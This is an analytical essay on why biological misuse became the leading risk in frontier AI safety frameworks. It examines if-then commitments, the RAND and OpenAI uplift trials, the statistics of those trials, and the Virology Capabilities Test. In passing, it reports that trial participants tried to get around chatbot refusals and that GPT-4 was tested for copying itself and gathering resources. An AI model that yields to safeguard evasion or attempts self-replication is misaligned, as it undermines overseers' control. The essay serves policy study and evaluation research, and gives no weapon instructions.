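# Measurable tests and the priority of biological risk in frontier AI policy

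## How a feared harm becomes a number that a rule can use

Biological misuse of artificial intelligence is the use of an AI system to help make or release a biological weapon. From 2023 it was the most prominent severe risk in AI companies' safety frameworks. These are published policies stating which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. They cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Many of them group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons under the label CBRN. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, compares the frameworks of six member companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). All six include some version of the concern that a model could significantly help people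 with little scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them.

According to one account, the measurability explanation, biological risk led AI policy because researchers could test for it and express the result in numbers. They could write a virology exam, give it to both specialists and a model, and compare the scores. They could also recruit volunteers, give half of them the model, and see which group did better. On this account, other fears were harder to test and express in numbers. These included loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably correct or stop them, and societal harms, which spread over many people, such as mass persuasion, discrimination or job loss.

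### From a scenario to a rule

A company or legislator who wants to act on such a fear needs a threat scenario, which describes who might do what with the model, and must work out which capability the scenario requires. Someone then designs a test of that capability and chooses a baseline, usually what people can already achieve without the model. A capability threshold sets the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary, and the last step is to act when a model reaches it.

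Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with the evaluation group METR on the first policies of this type, traced the steps from a feared harm to a rule in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model has capability X must have safeguard Y in place, and delays the model if the safeguard is not ready. In his example, a novice who wants a weapon of mass destruction uses an AI model as a substitute for an expert adviser. The relevant capability is giving advice good enough that this person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing the weapon. If a model has this capability, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be very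 unlikely to obtain them. A developer who cannot do both should not deploy or keep the model.

Karnofsky gave figures for these terms in two of the paper's notes. The novice has a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A substantial chance is, "for instance, greater than 10 percent". He offered these figures as illustrations and did not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

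Part of the appeal was political. Karnofsky thought that people who expected dangerous models soon and people who never expected them could sign the same commitment. The first group would expect it to lead to real safeguards, and the second would expect it to require little more than paying for tests. Because both groups rely on the test to settle their disagreement about the danger, the commitment is only as good as the test.

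A test's result depends partly on its baseline, and companies have chosen different ones. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI used the tools of 2021, and Amazon used whatever research and tools were publicly available at the time. If the baseline is updated as ordinary resources improve, the gap between those resources and the models can stay the same while both become more dangerous. Fixing the baseline to one year avoids this problem, but the baseline then becomes outdated. The frameworks set their thresholds at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and none of those words has an agreed size, so a company can run an exact test and still have to decide for itself whether the result is large.

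Karnofsky also conceded that if-then commitments suit some risks better than others. They work where the harm can be prevented and would come as a few separate catastrophes. Harms that build up over many smaller incidents may instead require someone to notice the trend and respond. He left the criteria for choosing capabilities to a later piece, but the form of the rule already makes it a better fit for weapons risks than for harms such as discrimination.

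### Three kinds of test

A knowledge test is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which researchers score the same way for models and people. Human specialists' score on the test is called the expert baseline. Knowledge tests are cheap by the field's standards. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts the cost of developing one at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on each new model costs a fraction of that. Anyone with access can repeat the test, so it is the natural choice for tracking progress from model to model, but it gives no direct evidence about what a person could do with the answers.

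In a red-team exercise, experts pose as someone with bad intentions, follow up on the model's answers, try to get past its refusals, and judge how dangerous its help was. The Frontier Model Forum, in an earlier brief that sorts biological tests by method, distinguishes these exercises from knowledge tests because they are interactive and are used to find risks nobody had listed. The main expense is specialists' time, which is needed again for every model. Experts can turn their judgement into a number by rating the model's answers on a scale, but a different panel might have given a different number.

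An uplift trial comes closest to measuring the harm people fear. Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance from using an AI model, compared with the next best resource, usually the internet. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, give both groups the same task, on paper or in a laboratory, and compare their performance. A trial large enough to detect a realistic effect costs millions of dollars, according to SecureBio. But in a post on lessons from one such trial, METR (2026) says the main barrier is a shortage of talent, above all people who can run the operation. It adds that rigorous long studies do not fit AI companies' release schedules.

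These trials also go wrong in ways that drug trials seldom do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, lists several. The group "without AI" may use it anyway, because search engines now include AI and participants can open a chatbot at home. Participants who know each other may talk, and how hard participants try depends on what the organisers pay them for success.

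Researchers disagree about the purpose of a trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends strict statistics, with a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the customary 0.05. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tried out a protocol on volunteers and concluded that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, which should instead aim for a rich description of how AI changes the way people work. It added that nobody currently needs a single go or no-go answer from such a study. This is reasonable advice for scientists, but an if-then commitment is a go or no-go rule, and a company cannot use a rich description to determine whether its model has crossed the threshold.

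Karnofsky ranked possible tests by how closely they resemble the feared act. The closest is an experiment nobody could run, in which novices with and without the model try to make and release a real weapon. Laboratory tasks with harmless stand-ins come next, followed by trials in which a human expert plays the part of a future AI model. Researchers can use these trials to learn where advice helps most, and can write quicker tests from the transcripts. Simple questions about chemistry and biology rank last, but most of the tests that companies ran in 2024 were of this kind.

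### What a score can show

Suppose a watchmakers' guild fears that a chatbot could coach any beginner through the repair of a mechanical watch, so it writes a hundred questions about parts and tools. Working watchmakers answer 70 correctly on average, and the chatbot answers 30. The guild needn't worry for now, because a chatbot that confuses the parts is unlikely to get a beginner through a repair. This is a rule-out test. Answering the questions is easier than coaching a repair, so a low score is evidence that the danger is absent, but a high score proves little.

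A year later a new chatbot scores 92. The guild is no longer reassured, but it has learned very little, since many people who can name every part of a watch have never mended one. The next three chatbots score 97, 98 and 98. The test is now saturated, meaning that models score too high for it to distinguish between them, even though one of the three may be a far better coach than the others.

The guild cares about mended watches, but its questionnaire counts correct answers. The questionnaire therefore has little construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the thing it stands for. A better test would hand sixty beginners a broken watch each, give half of them the chatbot and the rest manuals and the internet, and count the watches that run after a week. But if the guild uses large, cheap watches because beginners ruin small, old ones, the results may not apply to small,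 old watches.

Biological testing has gone much the same way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that models have saturated one set of written questions on forming ideas, the earliest stage of a biological threat, but not tests of hands-on know-how and design. Anthropic (2026) described the consequence when it announced the third version of its safety framework. Its models passed most of its quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes were not strong evidence that the risk was high. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a long laboratory trial to help settle the question, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

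Karnofsky, who was by then at Anthropic and had a leading role in writing the change, said in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that he had overestimated how well capability tests would inform the world about risk. He also described "an enormous amount of pressure" inside the company to declare that its models lacked the capabilities at the higher thresholds, because crossing one would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down on its own. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. But any rule that ties a burdensome action to a test result gives the people interpreting the result a reason to favor a reading that avoids the action. The new version of the policy dropped the implied promise to pause unilaterally. Some commenters on the post objected that the if-then structure had been the point of the policy. Karnofsky replied that his earlier writing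 had always relied on regulation to make such commitments work, and had allowed for escape clauses.

### Capability and risk

Even a trial that gave a clear result would measure only capability. Risk also depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage each successful attack would do. Multiplying these three factors gives the expected harm.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) tries to link AI capability to expected deaths in one scenario, an epidemic started deliberately by a lone attacker or very small group. The model has six parameters: the number of people with a given level of training, the share of them who could do the laboratory work, the share the authorities would catch or stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the deaths if it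 does. A laboratory trial informs the second parameter. Righetti supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates able to do the work by 10 percentage points and also helps attackers plan. Under these assumptions, his estimate of the yearly probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which he equates to 12,000 more expected deaths a year.

The 90% ranges around those figures run from 0.02% to 1.4% and from 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%, close to his, also with wide ranges. A better trial would reduce the uncertainty in one input, but not in the estimate of how many people want to start an epidemic.

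*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes a similar approach. It estimates the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, asks experts how far a given test score should shift each factor in that estimate, and combines their answers by simulation. The final figure therefore rests partly on measurement and partly on expert judgement. A single uplift figure also doesn't fit every attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that a lone actor gains information but still lacks skill and equipment, whereas a state programme may gain less in relative terms but do more with a modest improvement. It also cautions against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer studies and laboratory work.

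Companies still mostly set their thresholds on capability. The Frontier Model Forum explains that a capability threshold is a less direct measure of risk than a risk threshold would be, but is easier to measure. Measurability clearly shaped the kind of threshold companies used for biology, but that does not show that it was why they chose biology.

### Three versions of the explanation

The strongest version of the measurability explanation is that biological risk became a priority because researchers found they could measure biological capability. If so, test results should predate the policy commitments, and the people who wrote the policies should cite those results as their reason for prioritizing biology. Other risks should also have moved up the agenda once someone built a good test for them.

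A more modest version of the claim is that tests strengthened a priority people already held for other reasons. If so, the record should show concern about biological weapons before there was much data, and test results just before the more burdensome steps, such as a company adopting a precisely worded threshold or switching on a safeguard. Risks without good tests would appear in the same documents but remain vaguely defined.

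Biological risk may instead have become a priority first, which then led to funding for the tests. If so, money and commitments should predate the main tests, and the people who built the tests should cite the existing concern as their motive. Biological risk would then look measurable largely because so many people had worked on measuring it, and a comparable effort on other risks should have made them more measurable too.

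All three compete with explanations that don't depend on tests: the severity of a pandemic, the companies' own interests, funders' preferences, and the appeal that a weapons threat has for security institutions.

The order of publication is some evidence against the strongest version of the claim. The Frontier Model Forum's list of public documents on biological tests has three entries from 2023 and 15 from 2024. All the controlled studies on the list are from 2024, after Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first frameworks in September and December 2023. This evidence is only suggestive, because the list does not claim to be complete and companies may have run tests they did not publish. Two of the three entries from 2023 are red-team exercises, which could have been enough to prompt the initial focus on biological risk.

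*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that uplift studies are most common for CBRN, presumably because reliable estimates of such rare and extreme risks are lacking. Experts whom the Federation of American Scientists (2026) consulted doubted that even uplift is easy to quantify, because biological data are uncertain, conditions vary from place to place, and laboratory work demands tacit skill. Researchers could, however, measure knowledge of biology quickly and cheaply.

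## The first commitments of 2023 and the first planning trials of January 2024

In March 2022, Fabio Urbina, of a small drug-discovery company in North Carolina, and three colleagues published *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*. Their software normally proposed molecules that might work as medicines and marked down any that looked toxic. For a conference on weapons control, they had it look for toxic molecules instead, and in less than six hours it proposed 40,000 that met the threshold they had set. That number became famous in the debate about AI and weapons before anyone had run a controlled trial of a chatbot.

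This figure is a count of a program's predictions. People understandably repeated it, since the number is large, the time is short, and it can alarm someone who knows no chemistry. The researchers made none of the molecules, however, and they did not compare the software with what a trained chemist could do without it. The software was also a specialist tool, unlike a chatbot that anyone can ask for help. The paper nevertheless became a standard reference in the debate about chatbots. Two years later, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, still listed it among the concerns that their trial of chatbots was meant to address.

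### Expert judgement in 2023

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked more than 50 outside experts, including specialists in biological risk, to probe the model. The system card, OpenAI's document describing the model's risks, reported their conclusions. Access to GPT-4 was not enough on its own to let someone make a weapon, but it could change what information that person could get, compared with ordinary search tools. The experts made this comparison by judgement, without a control group. The system card also reported a test of a severe risk other than biology. The evaluation group that later became METR had checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found it ineffective.

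In June 2023 a group at MIT published a classroom exercise that drew much more attention. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes how three groups of three or four students with no scientific training used chatbots to help them plan a biological attack. The organisers concluded that such models would make agents capable of causing a pandemic widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training. Peppin and colleagues point out that the exercise had no internet baseline, meaning a comparison group of similar students given the same assignment and a search engine. Without one, the organisers could not tell how much the chatbots had added.

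The first political commitments came the following month, on 21 July, when seven AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House that included testing their models before release. The list of risks they promised to examine began with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, followed by cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and societal risks such as bias. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, cite these commitments as part of the background to their own biological test.

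Four days after the White House event, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that AI tools could already fill in, incompletely and unreliably, some of the steps in making a biological weapon that a person could not learn from search engines or textbooks. Extrapolating from current systems, he said there was a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in all of them within two to three years. The next day Anthropic published its findings from the red-team exercise behind his testimony, in which biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours questioning its models. The company judged that a model without safeguards could help someone misuse biology more than the internet alone could, and that this added help was probably small but growing fairly fast.

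Here too, the comparison with the internet was expert opinion, and the urgency came from a forecast. Amodei also told the senators that Anthropic had already briefed US officials on the results, so some officials had heard the experts' findings before the public did. The order of publication therefore makes the evidence seem to have arrived later than it did, though that evidence was still expert judgement.

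In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that required stronger safeguards for any model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that showed a low level of autonomous ability. Its first priority on misuse was bioweapons evaluation. Anthropic still had to develop most of the tests, and planned to work with biosecurity experts to identify the threats and the relevant capabilities.

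President Biden's Executive Order 14110 followed on 30 October. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. The dangers it named included models that could "substantially lower the barrier for entry" to biological and other CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, and models that evade human control. Gizmodo later connected the quoted phrase with OpenAI's decision to publish a trial. The order gave biology special treatment in one respect, by setting a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The government has since rescinded the order.

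### RAND's trial of attack plans

RAND, an American policy research institute, was running a controlled trial while these commitments were being developed. The trial's chat logs date from August and September 2023, and RAND published the final results in January 2024.

Mouton and colleagues formed 12 teams of three people. Each was supposed to include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone used to working with language models. The teams played malicious groups in four invented scenarios, among them a doomsday cult and a private military company. RAND assigned the teams at random. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot, and one had the internet and a different chatbot. The report does not name the chatbots and calls them model A and model B. Every team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for a biological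 attack, and nobody did any laboratory work.

Eight experts scored the plans from 1, for a wholly unworkable plan, to 9, for a flawless one. Four judged whether the biology would work, and the other four, all security specialists, judged whether the operation would work. All eight first scored the plans individually. They then met for two days, during which those who had given a plan its lowest and highest scores explained their reasons, and afterwards everyone gave a final score.

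Mouton and colleagues calculated viability as the geometric mean of the two scores, which is the square root of their product. This penalises a plan that is sound in one respect and very weak in the other. One team using model A scored 4.50 for its operation and 1.25 for its biology, which gave it a viability score of 2.37. An ordinary average would have been 2.88.

Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams that also had a chatbot averaged 3.30. If the chatbots had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as this 0.22-point difference about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Teams with model A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with model B scored 0.56 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experts rated none of the plans satisfactory.

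The trial was very small, with four teams working without a chatbot and eight with one. Mouton and colleagues estimated that it could have detected a difference of about one point, and that they would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22. Their published statistics imply a 95% range from slightly more than one point worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 points would have been more than a fifth of the average score of the teams without a chatbot. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from those models in that setting, but hardly any evidence about a modest one.

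Scores differed much more between teams than between tools. When the first teams had trouble getting past the models' refusals, RAND added a team that was very experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations. Its plan scored 5.24, the highest of any team. However, only four experts graded the plan, and it was left out of the two-day meeting, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Based on the logs, the team also appeared to owe its success to careful reading of published research, with little contribution from the model or the members' skill with models.

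Two further teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. Both had a chatbot, but their plans ranked last and third from last of the 15. Of the teams in the trial, they were the most like the novices who were a concern in the 2023 policies. But RAND had no comparable team work with only the internet, so it could not tell whether these teams would have done worse without a chatbot.

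Model A refused to answer many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. RAND was therefore measuring what people could get from a chatbot with its safeguards on, which can be much less than the model could provide without them. The trial did not include any model without safeguards.

Mouton and colleagues at RAND concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the language models of summer 2023, but also wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that RAND had gone too far in announcing that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, because the trial dealt only with writing a plan.

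### OpenAI's trial

On 31 January 2024, within days of RAND's publication, OpenAI released its own trial. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) presents the trial as part of the work on OpenAI's first safety framework, published the month before. The aim was to develop a "tripwire", a test that would alert the company when a model warranted caution and further testing.

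The trial was larger than RAND's and partly avoided the problem of refusals. It had 100 participants who worked alone: 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, half had only the internet and half also had GPT-4. Everyone did the same five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in supervised sessions of up to five hours. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and the scoring rules. It based each task on a different biological agent so no participant would learn the whole process for any one agent.

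An expert from the consultancy scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second expert checked the scores. They rated accuracy, completeness and innovation on scales of 1 to 10. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it. For accuracy, a participant who missed a preliminary step got no credit for later ones. Walsh objected that someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score much like someone who got nothing right.

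Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. GPT-4 did not make the answers more innovative or the work faster, and participants did not find the tasks easier. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts without it.

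The experts and students used different models, so their results do not establish that GPT-4 helps experts more than beginners. For security reasons, OpenAI gave only the experts a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. By one rough count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The students' smaller gain may reflect their lack of knowledge, the refusals, or both. The trial therefore did not show what an unrestricted model could do for people with little training, who were the main worry in the policies.

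### One question or fifty

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy and that none of the differences was statistically significant. The finding about significance depends on how the company did its statistics.

A single test at the usual 5% level has a one in twenty chance of a false alarm, which means finding an effect where there is none. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 40%. To correct for this, the Bonferroni method divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures, in five tasks, for both experts and students, which makes 50 comparisons. If all 50 count towards the correction, each needs a p-value below 0.001 instead of 0.05. With only 25 people in each group, a difference has to be very large to pass.

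OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had looked only at total accuracy, because it would not have needed the correction.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of AI companies, argued that the footnote undermined the headline result. In his view, the correction is meant for researchers who test many relationships without a clear hypothesis. This trial didn't need it because it had one obvious question, whether people do better with the model. He thought OpenAI had probably made an honest mistake, but one that understated the danger. He also objected to the reassuring press coverage, because failing to find a significant effect in a small trial does not show that there is none.

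OpenAI does not seem to have answered him directly, but the appendix to its study contains part of a reply. The company reports there that it ran two kinds of statistical test and got the same result from both. It also warns against relying on significance at all, because standard methods are designed to prevent false alarms, whereas for a tripwire the worse mistake is to miss a real danger. The warning is sensible, but it seems inconsistent with the use of the Bonferroni correction, which makes missing a real effect more likely.

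Marcus is right that the trial gives no grounds for saying that GPT-4 had no effect, but his claim that it showed a significant effect is weaker. Total accuracy was a natural main measure, but perhaps so was completeness, or the number of people who reached a dangerous score. Researchers who pick the main measure after seeing the data can usually find one that shows a significant effect. Naming the measure in advance prevents this, and OpenAI does not claim to have done so. Marcus called for a larger trial of experts with a single test registered beforehand.

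Two of his other arguments are less convincing. OpenAI counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each of five tasks, and among experts the count was higher with GPT-4 on all five. Marcus compared this to tossing five coins and getting five tails, which happens one time in 32. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results, unlike coin tosses, are not independent. If the stronger biologists happened to be in the GPT-4 group, all five results would lean the same way.

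He also noted that on one task four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached this score, compared with one of the 25 without it, and described those with GPT-4 as four times more likely to succeed. That ratio is based on a difference of three people. If GPT-4 had no effect, at least four of the five successes would still fall in the GPT-4 group by chance about one time in six.

Statistical tests could not establish whether 0.88 points was a large difference. OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a sign of increased concern, but admitted it did not know how much extra access to information would be dangerous. Step-by-step methods were also easier to find online than it had expected. Because bioterrorism is nonetheless rare, OpenAI suspected that the real obstacles were laboratory access and skill, which the trial did not measure.

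### Which came first

By the time these trials appeared, biological weapons were already listed first in the White House commitments, and Anthropic's policy had made them its first area of effort. OpenAI wrote in January 2024 that RAND's trial was the only evidence on whether models improved access to dangerous biological information beyond what the internet offered. If that is right, none of the 2023 commitments was based on a published controlled result, which counts heavily against the strongest version of the measurability explanation.

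Red-team exercises can fairly be called measurements too, as someone who holds that version could reply. Biosecurity experts could question a model for a few weeks and report whether its answers were accurate and useful, and Amodei cited such a report to the Senate. This fits the idea that biology was convenient to test, but it does not explain why biology came first, because experts were also probing GPT-4 for help with cyberattacks, and METR's predecessor was testing whether the model could act on its own. Amodei based his case for urgency more on how bad an attack would be, and on what he expected models to be able to do in two or three years, than on what experts had found models could already do.

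Biological risk remained a priority even though the first controlled trials found only small effects. Some official bodies were less concerned, including the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which concluded in January 2024 that language models did not, at that time, significantly increase the risk of someone creating a biological weapon. But OpenAI read its own result as showing "a clear and urgent need for more work", and the companies kept biological risk in their frameworks.

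Biological risk may have remained a priority after the disappointing results because the priority never depended on the numbers. Or the companies may have done just what if-then commitments require, which is to keep a commitment in force for the next model when the current one falls short of the threshold. The second reading is kinder to the companies, but it gives measurement an uneven role, because a high result would have brought in new safeguards and a low one only led to another test.

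The January trials fit better with the idea that concern about biology came first and led to the measurements. OpenAI ran its trial to put an existing framework into practice. Mouton and colleagues began theirs before the executive order, but they too were responding to existing warnings, and they hoped to give regulators a standard method. Few people were doing this work. Gryphon Scientific took part in three of the four early studies of chatbots and biological attacks that Peppin and colleagues list. If a similar group of specialists had been writing tasks and scoring rules for another risk, that risk might also have been first measured in January 2024.

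The low results did not settle the scientific argument either. In 2025 Peppin and colleagues reviewed these studies and concluded that the available evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND itself published, that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. The trials of January 2024 cannot show which view is right, because they tested models from the summer of 2023.

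## The Virology Capabilities Test

RAND's teams spent seven weeks on their attack plans, and the chatbots they used were several months old when RAND published the results. A written exam is much quicker to repeat. In April 2025 the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, published an exam of 322 questions about practical problems in virology. They reported that OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Companies put scores from the test in their safety reports, and the result soon reached Congress and the press.

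### How SecureBio built the test

Many earlier biology tests asked for academic facts. In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, a virologist who helped develop the Virology Capabilities Test explains why the team wanted something different. Much of the work in a virology laboratory is finding out why an experiment failed, often by looking at an image, and researchers learn this more from colleagues than from textbooks. A test of this tacit knowledge (know-how that people seldom write down) should show more about how much practical help a model can give than a test of facts that anyone can look up.

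SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was almost six years. Sixty-eight of them wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions, and writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities. Non-experts also tried to answer the questions using web searches, and SecureBio removed the ones they could answer. Of the 322 questions left, 221 include an image.

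The developers focused on methods that could help an attacker as well as a vaccine researcher. They left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that they considered too hazardous. The remaining questions cover methods that researchers use every day, so the test does not directly measure how hazardous a model is, as SecureBio acknowledges.

In the answer format SecureBio recommends, each question lists four to ten statements, and the person or model must select all the correct ones and no others. There is no partial credit, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the AI company Reflection describes its own use of the test. Guessing rarely works, since four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024. But people who know a lot can also score badly. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors,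 will get a list of seven entirely right only 21% of the time (0.8⁷).

For the expert baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions matched to their stated specialities, excluding any they had written or reviewed. The experts could use the internet (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). They averaged 22.1%. About three dozen people took part, according to the May 2026 Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

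### What "outperforms 94% of expert virologists" means

On the whole test, o3 scored 43.8%, compared with 22.1% for the experts. This comparison is slightly unfair because the experts answered only questions in their own fields. SecureBio therefore also compared each expert with o3 on just the questions that expert had answered, and o3 did better than 94% of them.

OpenAI's o3 outscored most of the experts but still got more than half the questions wrong. Nor was it necessarily twice as good as the experts, because an answer counts only if every statement in the question is judged correctly, and this rule magnifies small differences. If every question had seven statements and errors were independent, the experts' score of 22.1% would mean judging about 81% of statements correctly, and o3's score of 43.8% would mean about 89%. That advantage is smaller than the headline figures suggest, but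 it is real, and it is important if a single mistake can ruin an experiment.

The percentile is also imprecise, because each expert answered only part of the test. Suppose each answered 20 questions, and all were equally skilled and would get 22% right in the long run. A model that would get 44% right in the long run would then outscore only about nine in ten of them, because of chance. So the two virologists whom o3 did not outscore may have been better than the others, or they may have been lucky. SecureBio's later tests have the same problem. In the human comparison for one of them, World-Class Biology, one expert answered only two questions in their field.

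With only 36 experts, each one accounts for almost three percentage points. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary that appeared with the test, reports that an older model, GPT-4o, did better than 53% of the experts, which would be 19 people. The trade publication eWeek reported that GPT-4o was more accurate than "most human virologists". That is true of this group, but it would not be if one or two members had done slightly better. According to eWeek, the group also included doctoral students.

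The answer key is based on agreement among a few virologists, which may explain part of the result. SecureBio thinks models are good at predicting what a group of experts would agree on because they were trained on the views of hundreds of specialists in papers and online forums, while a single expert knows only part of what those specialists know. The developers also found a few questions on which the models' answers consistently differed from the key, and began to wonder how to measure progress where experts are no longer a reliable standard.

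If this is right, a group of virologists would be a more demanding baseline than individuals. It is also closer to practice, since a virologist with a failed experiment usually asks colleagues. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant, made in March 2025, to test how groups of experts perform. The Hindustan Times later reported that the newest models scored 55% to 61%, on a par with teams of top virologists. On those figures, o3 would have been well ahead of most individuals in April 2025 but clearly behind a good team.

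### Two easier tests

Before the Virology Capabilities Test, companies relied heavily on two other sets of questions. One was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Ho and Berg thought many of these questions resembled a science quiz, possibly because WMDP's developers wanted to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge rather than measure laboratory skill. OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% on WMDP, compared with 60% for human experts, according to AI Frontiers.

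LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is closer to laboratory work. It covers tasks such as reading figures, handling genetic sequences and checking protocols (the written instructions for experiments). But FutureHouse designed it to test whether models make useful research assistants, and did not focus on dangerous work. For the protocol section, the developers inserted errors into published protocols and asked models to find them. Ho and Berg object that these errors may not resemble the ones people make, and that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. AI Frontiers reports that o3 scored 78% on this section, one percentage point below the experts.

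Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative about biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench, because its questions cover practical problems in working with viruses and the answers are hard to look up. By June 2025, models had also largely saturated the other two tests, while the best score on the virology test was still below 50%.

### Company reports, Congress and the press

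Companies began using the test before SecureBio published the final version. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the safety reports for three leading models from spring 2025. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all included some form of the test but presented it differently.

OpenAI used an easier format with one correct answer per question. In this format o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so o3 appeared to be no better at virology than o1. When SecureBio later ran both models in its recommended format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format probably missed this difference because scores had reached a ceiling.

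Unlike the other two companies, Google DeepMind gave error margins for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it left out the experts' score. Reed and colleagues added that score and found that Gemini's result looked much more impressive. They also warned that the two scores were not strictly comparable, because the experts had taken the harder format and Gemini the easier one.

None of the three reports stated in advance what result would disprove its conclusion about the model's capabilities. Ho and Berg similarly found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not set clear risk thresholds for any of their individual biological tests, though Anthropic had for some of its tests. This is a problem for the measurability explanation. If biology led AI policy because its tests provided a basis for thresholds, we would expect companies to have said which scores would trigger which safeguards. Most of them published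 scores and then made an overall judgement.

The scores could still have influenced that judgement. According to the Hindustan Times, results like these have influenced companies' recent decisions to add safeguards. In *SecureBio AI*, SecureBio's leaders Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write that speakers referred to the test throughout a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing on AI and biology. They add that all the frontier developers, including Meta and xAI, had cited SecureBio's tests in model reports or risk frameworks. SecureBio now licenses its tests to several companies and has contracts for biological testing with the US government and the EU's AI Office. Mueller and Donoughe have an interest in showing that their work matters, but they also say it is still an open question how scores translate into real risk.

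Commentators were less careful. AI Frontiers argued that publicly available models increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude". It reasoned that only a few hundred people from top virology programmes had the relevant skills and none had wanted to start a pandemic, but that a deliberate release would become far more likely if chatbots gave those skills to hundreds of millions of people.

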